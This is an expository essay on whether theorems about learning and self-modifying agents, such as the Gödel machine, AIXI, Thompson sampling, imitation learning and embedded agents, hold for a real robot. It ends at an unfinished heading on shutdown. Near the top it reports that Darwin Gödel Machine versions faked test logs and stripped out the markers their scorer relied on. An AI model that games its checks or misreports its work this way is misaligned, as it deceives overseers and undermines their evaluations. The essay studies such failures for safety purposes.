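The Gödel machine avoids harmful rewrites by accepting only those it can prove beneficial, but finding such proofs for realistic software has been impractical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that doesn't need a proof. It uses a language model to edit its own code, then tests the new version on a set of programming tasks. It keeps working versions in an archive, including some that score worse than their predecessors, and chooses from the archive which version to modify next. In the paper's experiments, the agent's score on a benchmark of real software faults rose from 20% to 50%.

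A system like this can adopt improvements that nobody could prove, and the gain was large. But it loses the guarantee that each rewrite raises expected utility, and has only a measurement of how each version did on certain tasks. If 80 versions all had a true success rate of 50% and each attempted 200 tasks, the best would still score eight or nine points above 50% by luck. Luck on this scale can't explain a rise of thirty points, but it could easily explain the last few.

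The measurement can also be wrong in a way that adding more tasks would not fix. Zhang and colleagues report that some versions faked records of software tests they had never run. When the researchers added a score to discourage this, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring relied on.

A robot that rewrites its own braking code needs a stricter test, because each rewrite is another chance for a harmful change to pass. As with the perception module, 3,000 clean tests give 95% confidence that a single change fails less than once in a thousand. If the robot makes 100 changes and its owners want 95% confidence that all of them meet that limit, each change needs about 7,600 clean tests. At a minute per test on the real machine, testing each change takes more than five days.

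## Check what happens while the robot is still learning its environment

Even with accurate sensors and a fast processor, a robot has to learn how its surroundings behave. Theorems about learning agents make three kinds of claim that are easy to confuse.

- *Optimal on average.* This is Bayes-optimality, which concerns the average over the environments in the agent's class M.
- *Optimal in the limit.* The agent's value approaches the best achievable value as time goes on. This is asymptotic optimality.
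- *Good while learning.* The agent loses little from its first turn onwards, or has only a small chance of crashing in its first hour.

The robot's owner mostly needs the claim about the learning period. Suppose the robot brakes too late on its first wet floor, slides down a staircase and breaks its axle. It may still be Bayes-optimal, like the robot that crashed on the oily floor. It may also be asymptotically optimal, because once it is lying at the bottom of the stairs with a broken axle, no other policy could do better.

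### Priors that stop an agent from exploring

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of the universal machine U, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much harm a bad choice can do. Its construction works for any policy that a computer can run. Suppose the policy is "stay on the charging dock" and values lie between 0 and 1. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ predicts while the robot stays on the dock, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it leaves. The paper's "dogmatic" prior gives ν and ξ weights in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small.

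With ε = 0.01, AIXI starts 99% sure that leaving the dock is disastrous, so leaving is worth at most about 0.0099 to it. If staying is worth more than 0.01, AIXI stays. Nothing it observes on the dock can change this, because ν and ξ give each of those observations the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights at 1 to ε.

The dogmatic prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it meets AIXI's formal requirements. Allowing only natural universal machines may not exclude it, because programs for the original machine need just 7 extra bits to run on the one that produces this prior. We could require short translations in both directions, but Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the problem to the choice of a reference machine.

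Some ordinary safety rules resemble this prior, such as "assume a fatal drop outside the mapped area". This rule is good if there is a stairwell there, but if there isn't, the robot will never find out, because everything it sees inside the mapped area fits both possibilities. For each disaster with a large weight, designers should therefore ask which observation would reduce that weight and whether the robot could make that observation safely.

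Even with a bad prior, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, so the robot on the dock learns what staying there is worth. Leike and Hutter also note an exception for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A Bayes-optimal policy for that class is asymptotically optimal if the agent looks further and further ahead over time.

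Whatever its prior, AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment in M and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

A robot that drives in circles is Pareto optimal in M because every rival does worse than it in some environment. For example, a rival that delivers parcels may act like the circling robot up to some turn. M contains an environment that reproduces their shared history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the circling robot's next action and 0 to an agent that takes any other. The rival does worse there, and the same argument works against any other rival. These environments need only finitely many states, so restricting M to finite POMDPs doesn't rule out the circling robot. Pareto optimality starts to exclude bad policies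 only when the designers remove environments that reward driving in circles.

### Optimal in the limit

Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on a prior. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two versions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment in M. Weak asymptotic optimality, discussed earlier, requires only that the shortfall's average over time go to zero. A weakly optimal agent may therefore make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero.

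Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments, for any computable discount function. In their proof, the action "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run pulls its value below ½. A second environment is identical until the agent has reached that stage. After that, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a run of 29 turns is enough for the proof. The agent never makes such a run, so its value stays at ½ or less, while choosing only "down" from that stage on would give a value of about ¾.

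An agent that sometimes acts at random can avoid this result. If it explores with probability 1/t on turn t, it explores about 7 times in the first thousand turns and 14 times in the first million. Exploration becomes rarer but never stops. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use random exploration to build an agent called Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones.

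Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, and it is more likely to follow one the more it expects to learn from it about which environment it is in. Its prior contains only finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability that it explores goes to zero. The proof requires that the agent does not look further and further ahead as it ages.

Weakly optimal agents exist for some discount functions, including the usual geometric one (γ, γ², γ³, ...), but not when turn k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). An agent with those weights looks ahead about as many turns as it has already taken. To test whether repeating an action for a long time earns more reward, it would have to repeat the action from turn t to turn 2t. It would have to run such tests again and again, and they would take up a fixed share of its turns. Lattimore and Hutter also show that no deterministic program can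 be weakly optimal in all computable environments, by much the same argument that shows AIXI is incomputable.

None of these theorems limits how long an agent can take to learn, and they define optimality relative to the agent's current situation. Lattimore and Hutter concede that an agent counts as optimal even if its own actions led it into a "hell" it cannot escape. They consider this problem unavoidable for learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

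### Recovering from mistakes

Regret does count the broken axle. A policy's regret after m turns is the total reward it has lost compared with following the best policy for the true environment from the first turn. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per turn goes to zero. For example, if regret were √m, the robot would have lost 100 units of reward after 10,000 turns and 1,000 after a million. A robot at the bottom of the stairs with a broken axle loses the same amount every turn, so its regret is linear.

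*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that an agent can have sublinear regret if its environment lets it recover from mistakes. The agent uses Thompson sampling. It picks an environment at random, with probability equal to that environment's current weight, and follows the best policy for it long enough to cover nearly all of the discount weight. Then it picks again. With γ = 0.99, 99% of the discount weight lies in the next 459 turns, or 46 seconds at ten turns a second.

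Suppose one robot follows the worst possible policy for t turns and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from then on shrinks to zero as t grows.

In a building with an open staircase, the worst policy drives the robot over the edge and breaks its axle, which no later policy can repair. This possibility alone makes the assumption false, however unlikely the robot is to choose that policy. The assumption can also fail when nothing breaks. Suppose the robot earns 1 per turn at its workplace and 0 elsewhere, and the worst policy takes it 60 turns away. With γ = 0.99, the drive back reduces its value by 45%, and this loss doesn't shrink as the robot gets older.

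No discount function helps with the axle, but Leike and colleagues discuss one that avoids this second failure, with weights of e^(−√t)/√t. The agent then looks further ahead the longer it runs, and it loses 26% of its value if it makes the same drive after 10,000 turns and 3% if it does so after a million.

Engineers can sometimes make the assumption true by training the robot in a pen with padded walls, no stairs, spare parts and someone to put it back on its wheels. There they can check that every mistake is reversible. The theorem may then apply while the robot is in the pen, if the class M contains the pen, but not when the robot is in the building.

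Sublinear regret also allows heavy losses early on. We can illustrate this by adding numbers to an example from Leike and colleagues. One action always gives a reward of 0.999. Of a hundred others, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1. With γ = 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent takes the reliable action and loses 0.1 over a hundred turns. Thompson sampling tries about fifty of the others before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. If a reward of 0 means a collision, the robot collides about fifty times for a possible gain of 0.001 per turn.

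### Why an asymptotically optimal agent keeps trying traps

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that asymptotic optimality itself leads an agent into traps. Their main assumption is that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum.

Suppose a robot has driven down a steep ramp nine times and gained nothing. The class of all computable environments includes one that matches everything the robot has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after a tenth descent. If the robot never makes that descent, it cannot tell this environment from the real one, and in this environment it falls short of the best value forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must do well in every environment in the class, so it has to go down a tenth time. By the same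 argument, it must then go down an eleventh time. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, from every situation that keeps recurring, such an agent tries every computable policy infinitely often, for any number of turns in a row.

Some of these policies may destroy the robot. If each attempt has at least probability ε of destroying it, the robot survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. If each new action carries a 1% risk of irreparable damage, the robot survives 200 such actions with probability 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, and 500 with probability below 0.01.

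The agent can avoid destruction only if it permanently loses the opportunity to be destroyed, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. For example, a robot with jammed wheels can no longer drive down the stairs. A gate across the staircase also meets the formal definition, although we wouldn't normally call that robot incapacitated. For weakly optimal agents, the result is slightly weaker and covers only opportunities that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

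The theorem gives no time by which the accident must happen, so a robot with a ten-year life might be retired first. It also depends on M containing environments in which a tenth descent leads to heaven. Engineers who use a finite class of realistic buildings can exclude those environments, and an agent can then be asymptotically optimal in the class without trying everything. But the guarantee then depends on the real building being in the class.

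AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal, may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives 0 until some unknown turn and 1 afterwards, and the agent assigns probability ½ to that turn never coming. With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth at least 0.59, so the agent explores. If it tries again on turn 100 and gets 0, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so it gives up for good. If the action starts giving 1 on turn 150, the agent never finds out. Cohen and colleagues think giving up is reasonable, given what happens to agents that don't.

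For a robot to have a 95% chance of surviving 200 new actions, the risk per action must be below about 1 in 3,900, if the risks are independent. By the rule of 3/n, establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 11,700 trials without damage. Because those trials can destroy a robot, they have to take place in a simulator or on expendable machines.

Cohen and colleagues propose having a mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, usually acts on its own beliefs but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but has to avoid actions that could wreck the robot, such as driving it down the stairs.

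For a robot, the mentor could be a person with a remote control. The guarantee still covers only Mentee's behaviour in the limit, and it requires the mentor's behaviour to be among the policies that Mentee considers possible. Between requests, Mentee may take an action the mentor never took if it wrongly believes that action is good. Cohen and colleagues describe a stricter agent by Kosoy, which takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it in that state. This agent's total regret is finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, but the result assumes a finite number of fully visible states.

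### When the real system is outside the class

These results also assume realizability, which is mild if M contains everything computable, but real controllers use much narrower classes. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while they run, are an early example. By about 1980, control theorists had proved for several designs that the tracking error goes to zero and all signals stay bounded, assuming that the plant (the system under control) had a known number of state variables.

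Charles Rohrs and colleagues then simulated such controllers on a plant with two more state variables than the proof allowed, and the controllers became unstable.

```
assumed plant:  2 / (s + 1)
actual plant:   2 / (s + 1)  ×  229 / (s² + 30s + 229)
```

The highest power of s in the denominator is the number of state variables, so the assumed plant has one (first-order) and the actual plant has three (third-order). The assumed plant could represent a motor that takes about a second to respond. The extra factor in the actual plant delays slow movements by a further 0.13 seconds, as a flexible coupling between motor and wheel might.

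If the controller pushes back with k times the measured output, the assumed plant is stable for every positive k, but the actual plant is unstable if k is above 17. At 2.6 cycles per second, the actual plant lags by half a cycle, so a push meant to oppose the motion reinforces it.

The best gain for Rohrs's target behaviour is k = 1, far below the value of about 17 at which the system becomes unstable. But the adaptive rule changes k in proportion to the tracking error times the output. A ripple in the sensor reading appears in both factors, and the average of its square is positive, so k keeps rising. By a rough calculation, with a constant target of 1, a ripple of amplitude 0.5 at the critical frequency and an adaptation rate of 1, k climbs from 1 to 17 in a little over a minute. A target that oscillated at that frequency also caused instability.

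Later designs limit this drift. Some stop adapting when the error is smaller than a known bound on the disturbance. Others pull the gains gently back towards their starting values or keep them within a fixed range. If the range for k ends at 5, the drift stops far below 17. These methods require numbers that the original proofs did not, such as the size of the disturbance or the range of safe gains. An engineer can measure that range by slowly raising the gain on a test stand until the wheel starts to oscillate. These methods also usually guarantee that the error stays bounded, not that it vanishes.

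### Learning from demonstrations

A robot can avoid much of the danger of exploring by imitating a person. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, engineers record what an expert does in each state and train a network to predict the action. The expert stays away from the stairs, so the network is given no examples of going there. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors in imitation can grow exponentially with the horizon H, the number of steps in the task.

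Earlier theorems were more encouraging because they mainly suited discrete actions, such as chess moves. An imitator can often choose exactly the expert's move, and the loss then grows no faster than a power of H. With a continuous action such as a steering angle, an imitator may be within a thousandth of a degree every time but never match the expert exactly, and under the earlier bounds each of these actions is a mistake.

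Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems that look easy to control because the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. The learner gets n demonstrations but doesn't know the dynamics and cannot experiment. They construct a family of such systems in which a learner can copy the expert to within a small error ε on the states that the expert visits. A policy is simple if it is smooth, has no memory, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. For every learner that produces a simple policy, there is a system in the family where the policy's error when run for H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H · ε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is 131 for H = 100 and over 17,000 for H = 200.

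The core of the proof is a pair of linear systems. With one choice of their parameter, and with p for the position along a line and q for the sideways error, they are

```
system 1:  next q =  1.5q   + 0.75p + u₁     next p = −0.75q + u₂
system 2:  next q = −0.875q + 0.75p + u₁     next p = u₂
```

Both systems settle down if the controls, u₁ and u₂, are zero. In system 1, this depends on the term 0.75p, which brings q back towards zero. In the relevant demonstrations, q is always zero and the expert sets u₁ = −0.75p, which cancels that term. The expert knows how to correct a sideways error in either system, but none occurs in these demonstrations.

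An imitator that copies the expert on the line uses u₁ = aq − 0.75p near it, for some number a that the demonstrations don't determine. Each step then multiplies the sideways error q by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2. The error shrinks in system 1 only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a works in both. The best compromise multiplies the size of the error by 1.19 per step in both systems, so an error of 1 mm grows to 3 cm after 20 steps and to almost a metre after 40. In the full construction, the first small error comes from other starting states, where the expert's action follows a curve that the learner can only approximate.

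This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a typical demonstration set has the problem. It also depends on the dynamics being unknown, because otherwise the learner could be restricted to policies that stabilise the system. The result is worse if the system may be unstable without control, as a balancing robot is. With enough state variables, the error can then grow like 2^H, up to a ceiling, for any policy learned from demonstrations alone.

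Simchowitz and colleagues also trained imitators on their hard stable system. During training, the imitators' error on held-out demonstrations fell, but their error when controlling the system rose. Random controls eventually did better than all the learned policies, because the system damps random pushes. So a low error on recorded demonstrations is weak evidence that a robot will stay on course.

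The error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H if the expert's control is stabilising and the expert's states are spread out in every direction around the usual path. Policies that are not simple can also help. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random start, did better in the experiments. Action chunking, in which the robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out without taking a new observation, helped further.

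*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that long enough chunks of actions guarantee stable behaviour if the system is stable without feedback. It also analyses adding noise during some demonstrations, so that the data include the expert's recoveries from small deviations.

Chunking conflicts with the braking proof. At ten actions a second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.8 seconds, during which the braking robot travels 1.6 m at full speed without using a new reading. Designers who want both chunking and the proof's guarantee need a separate braking rule that can interrupt a chunk.

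### Learning a linear model by experiment

For some linear control problems, engineers can calculate how much data a robot needs. Suppose the line-following robot has a perfect sensor and follows the rule x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), but doesn't know that A is 0.95. It records N steps without steering, estimates A by least squares, then uses the LQR gain for that estimate. The typical error in A is about 0.31/√N. After 100 steps, or ten seconds, the error is 0.03, and the resulting gain raises the average cost by about 0.1%. Four times as much data halves the error and cuts the extra cost to about 0.03%.

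Control theorists have proved bounds of this kind for systems with many state variables. Unlike the guarantees for Inq or Thompson sampling, these bounds hold with a stated probability after a finite number of steps. They mainly assume that the system is linear, that its disturbances behave as modelled, and that the data include enough variation in every direction of motion that matters.

Linearity alone doesn't make learning fast, since the two systems in the imitation proof are linear too. The line-following robot learns quickly because disturbances push it to both sides of the line, so its data show how sideways errors develop. A single experiment would also show which of the two imitation systems is real. If the robot starts at p = 0, is pushed 1 cm sideways and receives no control for one step, the error becomes 1.5 cm on the same side in system 1 and 0.9 cm on the other side in system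 2.

The robot still has to be safe during the experiment. Without steering, the line-follower's distance from the line has a standard deviation of 32 cm, compared with 11 cm under the best controller. It therefore needs about a metre of free floor on each side while it learns. If A were above 1, the robot would drift away exponentially, and the engineers would need a rough controller to keep it near the line while they collected data for a better one.

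## Check whether the theorem treats the robot's body as part of the world

Even a robot that learns without accidents may stop matching the agent that the theorem describes. In the standard model, nothing in the environment can alter the agent's policy, slow it down or switch it off. This assumption is built into AIXI's formula, where every future action comes from a maximum and no term covers the possibility that something else will choose the action.

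On the braking robot, several kinds of physical event break or shift this boundary between agent and environment.

- Wear changes what an action does. Worn brakes, for example, need more room to stop the robot.
- A knock can change what a percept means. If it bends the range sensor's bracket back by 10 cm, every obstacle appears 10 cm further from the bumper.
- A flat battery or a crushed circuit board ends the exchange of actions and percepts.
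- A flipped memory bit or a failed software update replaces the policy π with some other policy, and the robot goes on acting.
- The computation itself produces heat and drains the battery, whatever action it arrives at.

### The anvil argument

Critics of AIXI often imagine it running on an impossibly fast chip inside a robot and receiving rewards for scientific discoveries. It drops an anvil on its own chip to see what happens. They argue that AIXI cannot foresee that its percepts will end, because each of its hypotheses is a program that turns actions into percepts. It can only predict what the camera will show after the anvil lands. AIXI is also incomputable and considers only computable environments, so no evidence could convince it that its decisions come from the chip.

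An AIXI specialist replied that death is less special than this suggests. For an agent that knows only percepts, destruction is much the same as a camera that stays black forever and a reward that stays at its lowest value. A short program can produce those percepts, so AIXI considers this possibility. A change to the body, such as the command for the left arm moving the right arm from turn 718 onwards, is also just another computable environment. Every learner, including a child, has the problem of not knowing that anvils are dangerous before dropping one, and a teacher can help by giving low rewards near the anvil.

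The reply is right about motors and cameras, but it is less reassuring for a robot because the robot's designers use a much narrower class M than AIXI's. The braking proof assumes one value for the brakes, so its class doesn't include worn brakes until someone adds them and recalculates the stopping distance.

The reply even covers some changes of software. We can describe a failed update as an environment that stops responding to the agent's actions after turn 718 and follows another program instead. If that program is computable, so is the environment. The program cannot be AIXI itself, though, because no computable environment contains AIXI. AIXItl has a similar limitation, since it considers only programs shorter than its own code.

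So the claim that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction is too strong, but two parts of the objection still hold. An agent has trouble learning about an event it can experience only once, and the model leaves out any effect the agent's computation has on the world other than through its actions.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show how AIXI's existing definition can represent death. Some of the programs in AIXI's class stop producing output, and no general procedure can filter them all out. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1, which makes its prediction a semimeasure instead of an ordinary probability distribution. If the only possible percepts are "clear path" and "obstacle", and AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, then 0.05 is missing.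 Martin and colleagues interpret this as a 5% chance of death, meaning that no percept arrives and the agent never acts again.

They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like entering a state where it receives a reward of 0 forever. This is because missing futures and futures in which every reward is 0 both add nothing to the sum.

Death therefore counts as a reward of 0, so shifting every reward by the same amount can change what the robot does. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 per turn by working, and driving down the stairs would certainly destroy it. It keeps working, because 0.6 is better than 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward would change nothing in an ordinary decision problem, but here working would earn −0.4 per turn while death still counted as 0, so the robot would drive down the stairs. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows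 its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when they are negative.

Robot designers can make this mistake even without using semimeasures. If they give a robot a small penalty for every second a delivery takes, and a crash ends the delivery with no further penalty, then crashing early may be the best policy. They should give the crash an explicit reward that is lower than the total reward for any delivery.

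Survival is misleading evidence of safety for an agent that doesn't know its environment. Suppose every trip past an open staircase has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. AIXI starts with equal weights on this environment and on an otherwise identical one without the risk. Each trip it survives multiplies the risky environment's weight relative to the safe one's by 0.99, so after 500 trips the safe environment has 99.3% of the weight. Out of 10,000 such robots, about 66 would complete 500 trips, and each of those would be 99.3% sure that there is no danger.

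Bayes' rule is working correctly here. If another 10,000 robots worked in a safe building, 99.3% of all the survivors would be in that building. But this average doesn't help an owner whose staircase is open. Martin and colleagues prove that as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk from the actions it takes goes to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still expect to die from actions it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff.

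The operator can correct for this by keeping the records outside the robots. If 1,000 robots each pass the staircase once, about ten are wrecked, and their records show a risk that no surviving robot could learn from its own experience.

### When the computation itself matters

Two programs that always choose the same actions have the same value V(π, μ) by definition, but on a robot their values may differ. If one program makes the processor draw 10 W and the other 50 W, a 100 Wh battery runs the first for ten hours and the second for two, not counting the power the motors use.

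Critics of AIXI designed a game around this gap. A robot carries cargo worth $1 and meets a trader with cargo worth $100. The trader will swap only if the first eight registers of the robot's memory contain a simple program that visibly commits it to dropping its cargo. A short hand-written program wins the $100 cargo. AIXItl never does, however often it plays, because its actions control only the output register and the trader also inspects the registers that hold its code. The proof that AIXItl does at least as well as every program within its limits on time and length assumes that the environment responds only to actions, so it doesn't cover this game.

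If AIXItl's output were connected to its own code, its first action might replace that code with a program that no longer satisfies the theorem. A more careful design runs AIXItl as a planner that writes a complete program for each turn, then restores the planner from a backup. Such a machine could in principle learn to make the trade. The outcome of the game therefore depends on how the designers connect the algorithm to the hardware, so the game doesn't show that no machine running AIXItl could win. The planner still doesn't control the backup, and a different trader could object to that.

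The robot's computation can affect its reward even if nobody reads its memory. In a second game, an opponent cooperates only if the robot stays cool, because heat suggests that the robot is calculating how to exploit the opponent. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if the opponent refuses. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs every turn, so it is always hot and gets 1.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that when the environment contains the agent's code, for every agent some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1. No agent can then be asymptotically as good as every other in all environments. A guarantee that covers every environment in M therefore holds only if M excludes such environments. Excluding them is usually reasonable for a warehouse robot, but its designers should check that heat, battery use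 and access to its memory don't affect the task.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to treat AIXI as part of the world. Their agent, joint AIXI, uses a single prior for the whole history, including its actions. It predicts its next action the same way it predicts its next camera image, but it still chooses the action by maximising expected reward.

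This makes the agent's actions evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. In one, the floor is dry and the robot drives fast 90% of the time. In the other, the floor is oily and the robot drives fast 10% of the time. When joint AIXI considers driving fast, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a dry floor to 90%. Ordinary AIXI leaves it at 50%, because driving fast doesn't change whether the floor is oily. Philosophers call joint AIXI's way of reasoning evidential decision theory.

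Joint AIXI also has a realizability problem, because it chooses its actions by a procedure that is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class. The true history of actions and percepts therefore comes from outside the class, and the usual proof that Bayesian predictions converge doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter allow for the worst case by treating the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

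They then test the agent on an environment that copies each action, 0 or 1, back as the percept. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly. If the copying environment has a prior weight of 2^(−20), the product of the probabilities that AIXI gives to the correct percepts never falls below 2^(−20), so AIXI can give the correct percept a probability of ½ or less at most 20 times. For joint AIXI, there is a sequence of actions for which that product falls to zero and the probability of the correct percept never settles at 1.

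Normalisation fixes this by scaling up the probabilities until they add up to 1, so predictions of 0.6 and 0.1 become about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised predictor learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions.

Normalisation only redistributes missing probability. Since it fixes the problem, the original predictor must have learned which bit the environment would copy, while repeatedly giving substantial probability to there being no further percept. On Martin and colleagues' interpretation, it kept wrongly predicting a substantial chance of death. Normalisation prevents this error by removing missing probability altogether, so the designers must represent death in some other way, such as a state with a fixed reward.

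The failure is proved only for an adversarially chosen sequence of actions, which Joint AIXI might never choose. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether Joint AIXI behaves well in practice. They note that the harmful sequence cannot be computable, so a robot running a deterministic program in the copying environment could never produce it. More important for engineers, the repair covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random ones, which include any world seen through a noisy sensor.

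### Agents that are part of what they model

A better repair would include the agent itself among the possibilities it considers. But an agent that simulates itself has to simulate its simulation, and so on forever. A reflective oracle avoids this regress. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", even if the program itself consults the oracle. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random when it is exactly p.

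The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules permit both answers in that case.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use such oracles to define a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to policies in the class. An agent can then consider worlds that contain agents as capable as itself. If several agents use suitable versions of Thompson sampling in a computable game whose rules they don't know, the probability that each one's policy is within ε of a best response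 goes to 1. The agents must all consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate players. A single agent that predicts only itself doesn't have this problem.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is such an agent. It keeps a weighted mixture of environments and another of policies it might be following. After each action, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted that action. It then plans only one action ahead and evaluates the rest of the future as if the mixture of policies will choose the later actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this to temporal-difference learning, a standard method that gradually improves value estimates using later ones.

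This is attractive for robots because the agent can learn from experience that it tends to steer badly after a collision, instead of assuming that it will always act perfectly. But Self-AIXI's prior treats policy and environment as independent, so the agent does not treat its bad steering as evidence that, say, the building is hot enough to disturb its electronics.

The proof that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance assumes that the agent's own policy is in its policy class, without showing that a suitable class exists. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle, but they note that the proof also needs a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold in any case. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids these assumptions by making the agent act at random with probability ε. This is enough to prove that the agent becomes nearly optimal in the limit. But with ε = 0.01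 and ten actions a second, a robot would take a random action about every ten seconds, even at the top of a staircase, where it could fall.

Meulemans and colleagues drop the independence assumption for their embedded agents. Each hypothesis such an agent considers describes a universe that includes the agent itself, so the agent's own behaviour can be evidence about other agents that resemble it. Suppose two robots with the same software approach a narrow door. If both slow down, each gets a reward of 3. If both rush, they jam and get 1 each. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A robot that treats the other's choice as fixed will rush, because rushing earns a higher reward whatever the other does. An embedded agent that expects its copy to make the same choice will slow down.

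Unlike joint AIXI, these agents are included in the class of models they consider, so their predictions converge. Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of them converge to behaviour that is nearly optimal given each agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. A robot that slows down at the door, expecting the other robot to do the same, does badly if a software update has made the other one rush.

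Orseau and Ring go furthest in treating the agent as part of the world. In the first version of their model, the agent proposes its own next program on every turn, but the environment decides which program it gets, so damage, updates and altered memory are ordinary events. They say that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can predict such changes to its own code. In the second version, the environment also runs the program, as a physical processor does. The designers choose only the initial program, which can be at most l bits long. The best one maximises expected utility over everything the world may later do to it.

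For example, Orseau and Ring imagine an agent made of cells in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. Its utility is 1 as long as a pattern they call its "heart" survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to avoid them.

This model can represent every event listed at the start of this section, but it mainly defines the best agent, and there are hardly any theorems about how well a particular agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it makes enough assumptions to be a useful theory. It requires probabilities that describe the whole universe the agent lives in, and Orseau and Ring themselves admit that we know too little about them.

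| Proposal | What it can represent | What is proved | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Agents as capable as itself | Near-best responses in the limit, with Thompson sampling | In the limit, with no deadline |
| Self-AIXI | Uncertainty about its own later actions | Near-optimality in the limit, with random actions added | In the limit, if it uses a suitable reflective oracle |
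| Embedded universal agents | Agent and surroundings as one universe | Convergence to near-optimal behaviour given their beliefs | An idealisation built on reflective oracles |
| Space-time embedded agents | Any change to code, memory or processor | Mainly a definition of the best initial program | The program runs on the machine, but no general method finds the best one |

### Drawing the boundary on a real robot

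A simpler argument gives an engineer a usable bound for a robot whose controller might break, which none of these proposals does. It treats only the processor and its memory as the agent. The motors, brakes, brackets and battery belong to the environment, so M has to be wide enough to include their wear. Let δ be the probability that something changes or stops the controller during the task. Until that happens, the robot does exactly what the theorem's agent would do, so if the theorem guarantees a result with probability p, the robot achieves it with probability at least p − δ.

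If the controller fails on average once in 10,000 hours, δ is about 0.0008 for an eight-hour shift. Designers can reduce the harm further with spring-applied brakes that electric power holds open. If the power fails, the brakes stop the robot, although designers still have to allow for the stopping distance.

The engineers have to measure δ while the robot follows π, because a robot that bumps into shelves all day damages its controller sooner than one that stays on its dock. The bound also applies only to guarantees about what π achieves. It doesn't rule out a better program, since one that chose the same actions with less computation might keep the battery going several hours longer.

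## Apply the checks to theorems about shutdown and power-seeking

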